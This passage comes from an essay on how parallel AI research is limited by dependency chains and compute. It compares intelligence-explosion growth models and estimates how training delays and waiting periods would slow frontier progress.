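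This matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

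A simple version shows how much this can matter. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, let raw research input grow in proportion to A, and let the growth rate of A be proportional to

(effective research input)^0.6 / A^0.3

These exponents are invented. If the ceiling limits research from the start, the results after A has grown 1,024-fold are:

| How the ceiling behaves | Growth of the ceiling | Growth rate of A compared with the start |
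|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with research input | 1,024-fold | 8 times |
| Rises more slowly | 181-fold | 2.8 times |
| Rises just enough for steady growth | 32-fold | unchanged |
| Does not rise | none | one eighth |

We can't predict from past data which row to expect. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, the ceiling has seldom mattered, and we can infer little about where it is from historical growth rates.

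Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, and lists several ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they wouldn't leave to found a competitor. Developers could also make them think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, though, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

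Another reply is that copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers are useful. Some forecasters also expect future AIs to exchange complex internal states directly. That might remove most of the coordination problem, but experiments would still have serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for earlier ones.

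Trammell calls the size of these constraints an important question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. The aim would be to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work, and to test whether better coordination tools move it. The longer paper behind the report also suggests studying the history of such improvements to see which ones researchers could have discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

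In the agent experiment, the organisers could also separate the effect of speed from that of number by comparing 100 agents at full speed with 200 at half speed. Both teams produce the same amount of text per hour, so if the smaller team clearly does better, either the length of the chain of dependent steps or the time and effort spent on coordination is limiting the larger one. Giving half the teams problems that divide into independent parts would help distinguish these explanations.

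### How growth models treat parallel research

Most recent models of automated AI research use a constant penalty. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a human. They estimate that AI software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does.

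Davidson and Houlden's equations use a single quantity for cognitive labour, so doubling the number of AIs has the same effect as doubling their speed. Work-span analysis suggests that this understates the benefit of speed and overstates that of numbers. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective computing power might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That would turn 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times. If the invented programme's graph stayed the same, the change would cut its time from 110 days to 102.5. A larger gain would require the more capable AIs to find a shorter route. In a variant of the model, Davidson and Houlden partly allow for serial time by having developers use some of their software progress to shorten training runs.

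Scarce computing power can also limit how far research can progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their research spending between staff and computing as prices changed. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress.

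Counting total research computing gave an estimate of 2.58, but counting experiments near the size of the largest models gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the estimates assume that research computing was always a third of training computing.

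Some research tasks may also be beyond AIs, however many of them work on the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises models in which enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do only some research tasks, and humans must do the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, if AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity to at most about 370 times that of the human staff alone. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The limit on research capacity comes from the tasks that only humans can do, not from the order in which tasks must be done, and the penalty for parallel effort is again a power law.

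Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about such bottlenecks. In their model, described in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In one simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. But automating every task doesn't remove the dependencies between tasks, so this result doesn't answer Trammell's argument about order.

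*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lets the returns to simultaneous research effort change over time, so it can represent a ceiling as a return that falls towards zero. By its rough estimate, a one-unit rise in AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself, and the recent figure is about 9% and rising. It lists human labour, data and several kinds of computing power as bottlenecks, but not the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

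| Model | Returns to parallel effort | What can hold progress back |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | constant exponent | limits on how efficient software can be |
| Whitfill and Wu | constant exponent | large experiments, in one version |
| Tadepalli | constant exponent | tasks that only humans can do |
| Cunningham and colleagues | exponent that can change | labour, data and computing power |
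| Trammell | ceiling that rises with technology | ways to divide and combine research |

None of these models contains a dependency graph, which is understandable because nobody has measured one for AI research. A model with a constant exponent, though, is more trustworthy for modest increases in the number of researchers than for a thousandfold increase.

### What a six-week training delay costs

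On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

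A day later, Lifland (2026) reported a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two don't contradict each other, because Amodei compared the delay with the gaps between competitors, while Lifland estimated when a certain level of capability would arrive.

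One possible explanation is slack. If a six-week delay in pretraining delays the finish by only two to three days, pretraining would have had 39 or 40 days of slack. That would be plausible if the work that needs the new model couldn't have started during those days anyway.

But Lifland's explanation is that research and development continue in the meantime. Researchers can keep working with the existing model and can improve it by reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the usual measure of pretraining progress doesn't reflect this stage. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would simply use the time and chips for reinforcement learning.

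Better algorithms also accumulate while a training run waits, and the run can use all of them when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this overhang as a reason not to block training. The delay changes the task, because the run produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier. On this account, the delay slows research a little instead of using up slack. Losing two to three days in six weeks means research runs about 5% to 7% slower.

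The two explanations imply very different results for a longer delay. A six-month delay would set progress back about 140 days if pretraining has 40 days of slack, but only 9 to 13 days if research just runs 5% to 7% slower. Running the AI Futures Project's model with longer delays would show which explanation fits the model better, though not which fits a real company.

A rule that delays every generation of models causes a longer total delay, because the waits add up along the chain of generations. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied such waits throughout the development of superintelligence.

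| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay divided by length of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days, dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 0.05–0.07 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 4 weeks, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 2.0 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days, superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 2.6 |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days, superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 2.1 |

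The time lost is still only two or three times the length of a single wait, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

A measure that slows every path at once also slows the critical path, so slack on the other paths doesn't prevent a delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to develop new capabilities. It roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

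### Whether AI researchers can redraw the graph

All the bounds for the invented programme assume a fixed graph, but a large and capable staff would try to change it, for example by replacing physical tests with simulations. Trammell notes that an accurate enough simulator of the robot factory's production line would let engineers test many improvements in parallel. Suppose a simulator replaces the invented programme's 100 days of waiting with 10 days of computing and one 20-day physical test. The 100 fast researchers would then finish within 38 days instead of 108, a saving that adding more researchers could not achieve.

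If the physical test showed that the simulator was wrong, the researchers might have to start again. If each failure meant repeating the whole programme, the design would have to pass its final test at least 35% of the time for the simulator to save time on average. Somebody also has to build the simulator and check it against real measurements. If that took 70 days, the simulator would save no time on the first programme, though later ones would benefit.

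AI developers already replace large training runs with small ones, which are cheaper and usually finish sooner. Whitfill and Wu include this substitution in their second model as a multiplier. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand small experiments with the computing power of one full-size experiment. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss, which measures how well an AI model predicts text, can forecast the model's strength after pretraining.

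*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separately models two ways small experiments can mislead. A gain may disappear at full scale, or it may persist in test scores without making the AI more useful. AI can learn to avoid the first problem by comparing small runs with large ones. Usefulness is harder to measure, partly because it depends on real-world use. If AI improves at judging usefulness as fast as it improves at judging which gains will hold at full scale, *AI Takeoff* predicts AI that outperforms top experts by June 2027. If it improves at judging usefulness a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Because these rates are assumptions, the 20-month difference shows how much the forecast depends on AI's ability to judge usefulness, but not which date is right.

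Speculation is the most direct use for surplus researchers, but the number of branches multiplies at each stage. If every branch needs its own experiment, the company will run out of chips long before it runs out of researchers. AIs that predict results better could follow fewer branches, so a modest improvement in judgement may help speculation more than a much larger staff would.

Optimists can point out that nobody has yet designed research around a nearly unlimited supply of fast researchers, just as the slow company in the thought experiment hadn't designed its training runs to finish in a day. Today's longest chains may reflect a shortage of people to look for shorter ones. Trammell answers that finding ways to divide research is itself research, with chains of its own. A simulator that eventually saves months may first take several rounds of building and testing, and those rounds come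 at the start of the critical path.
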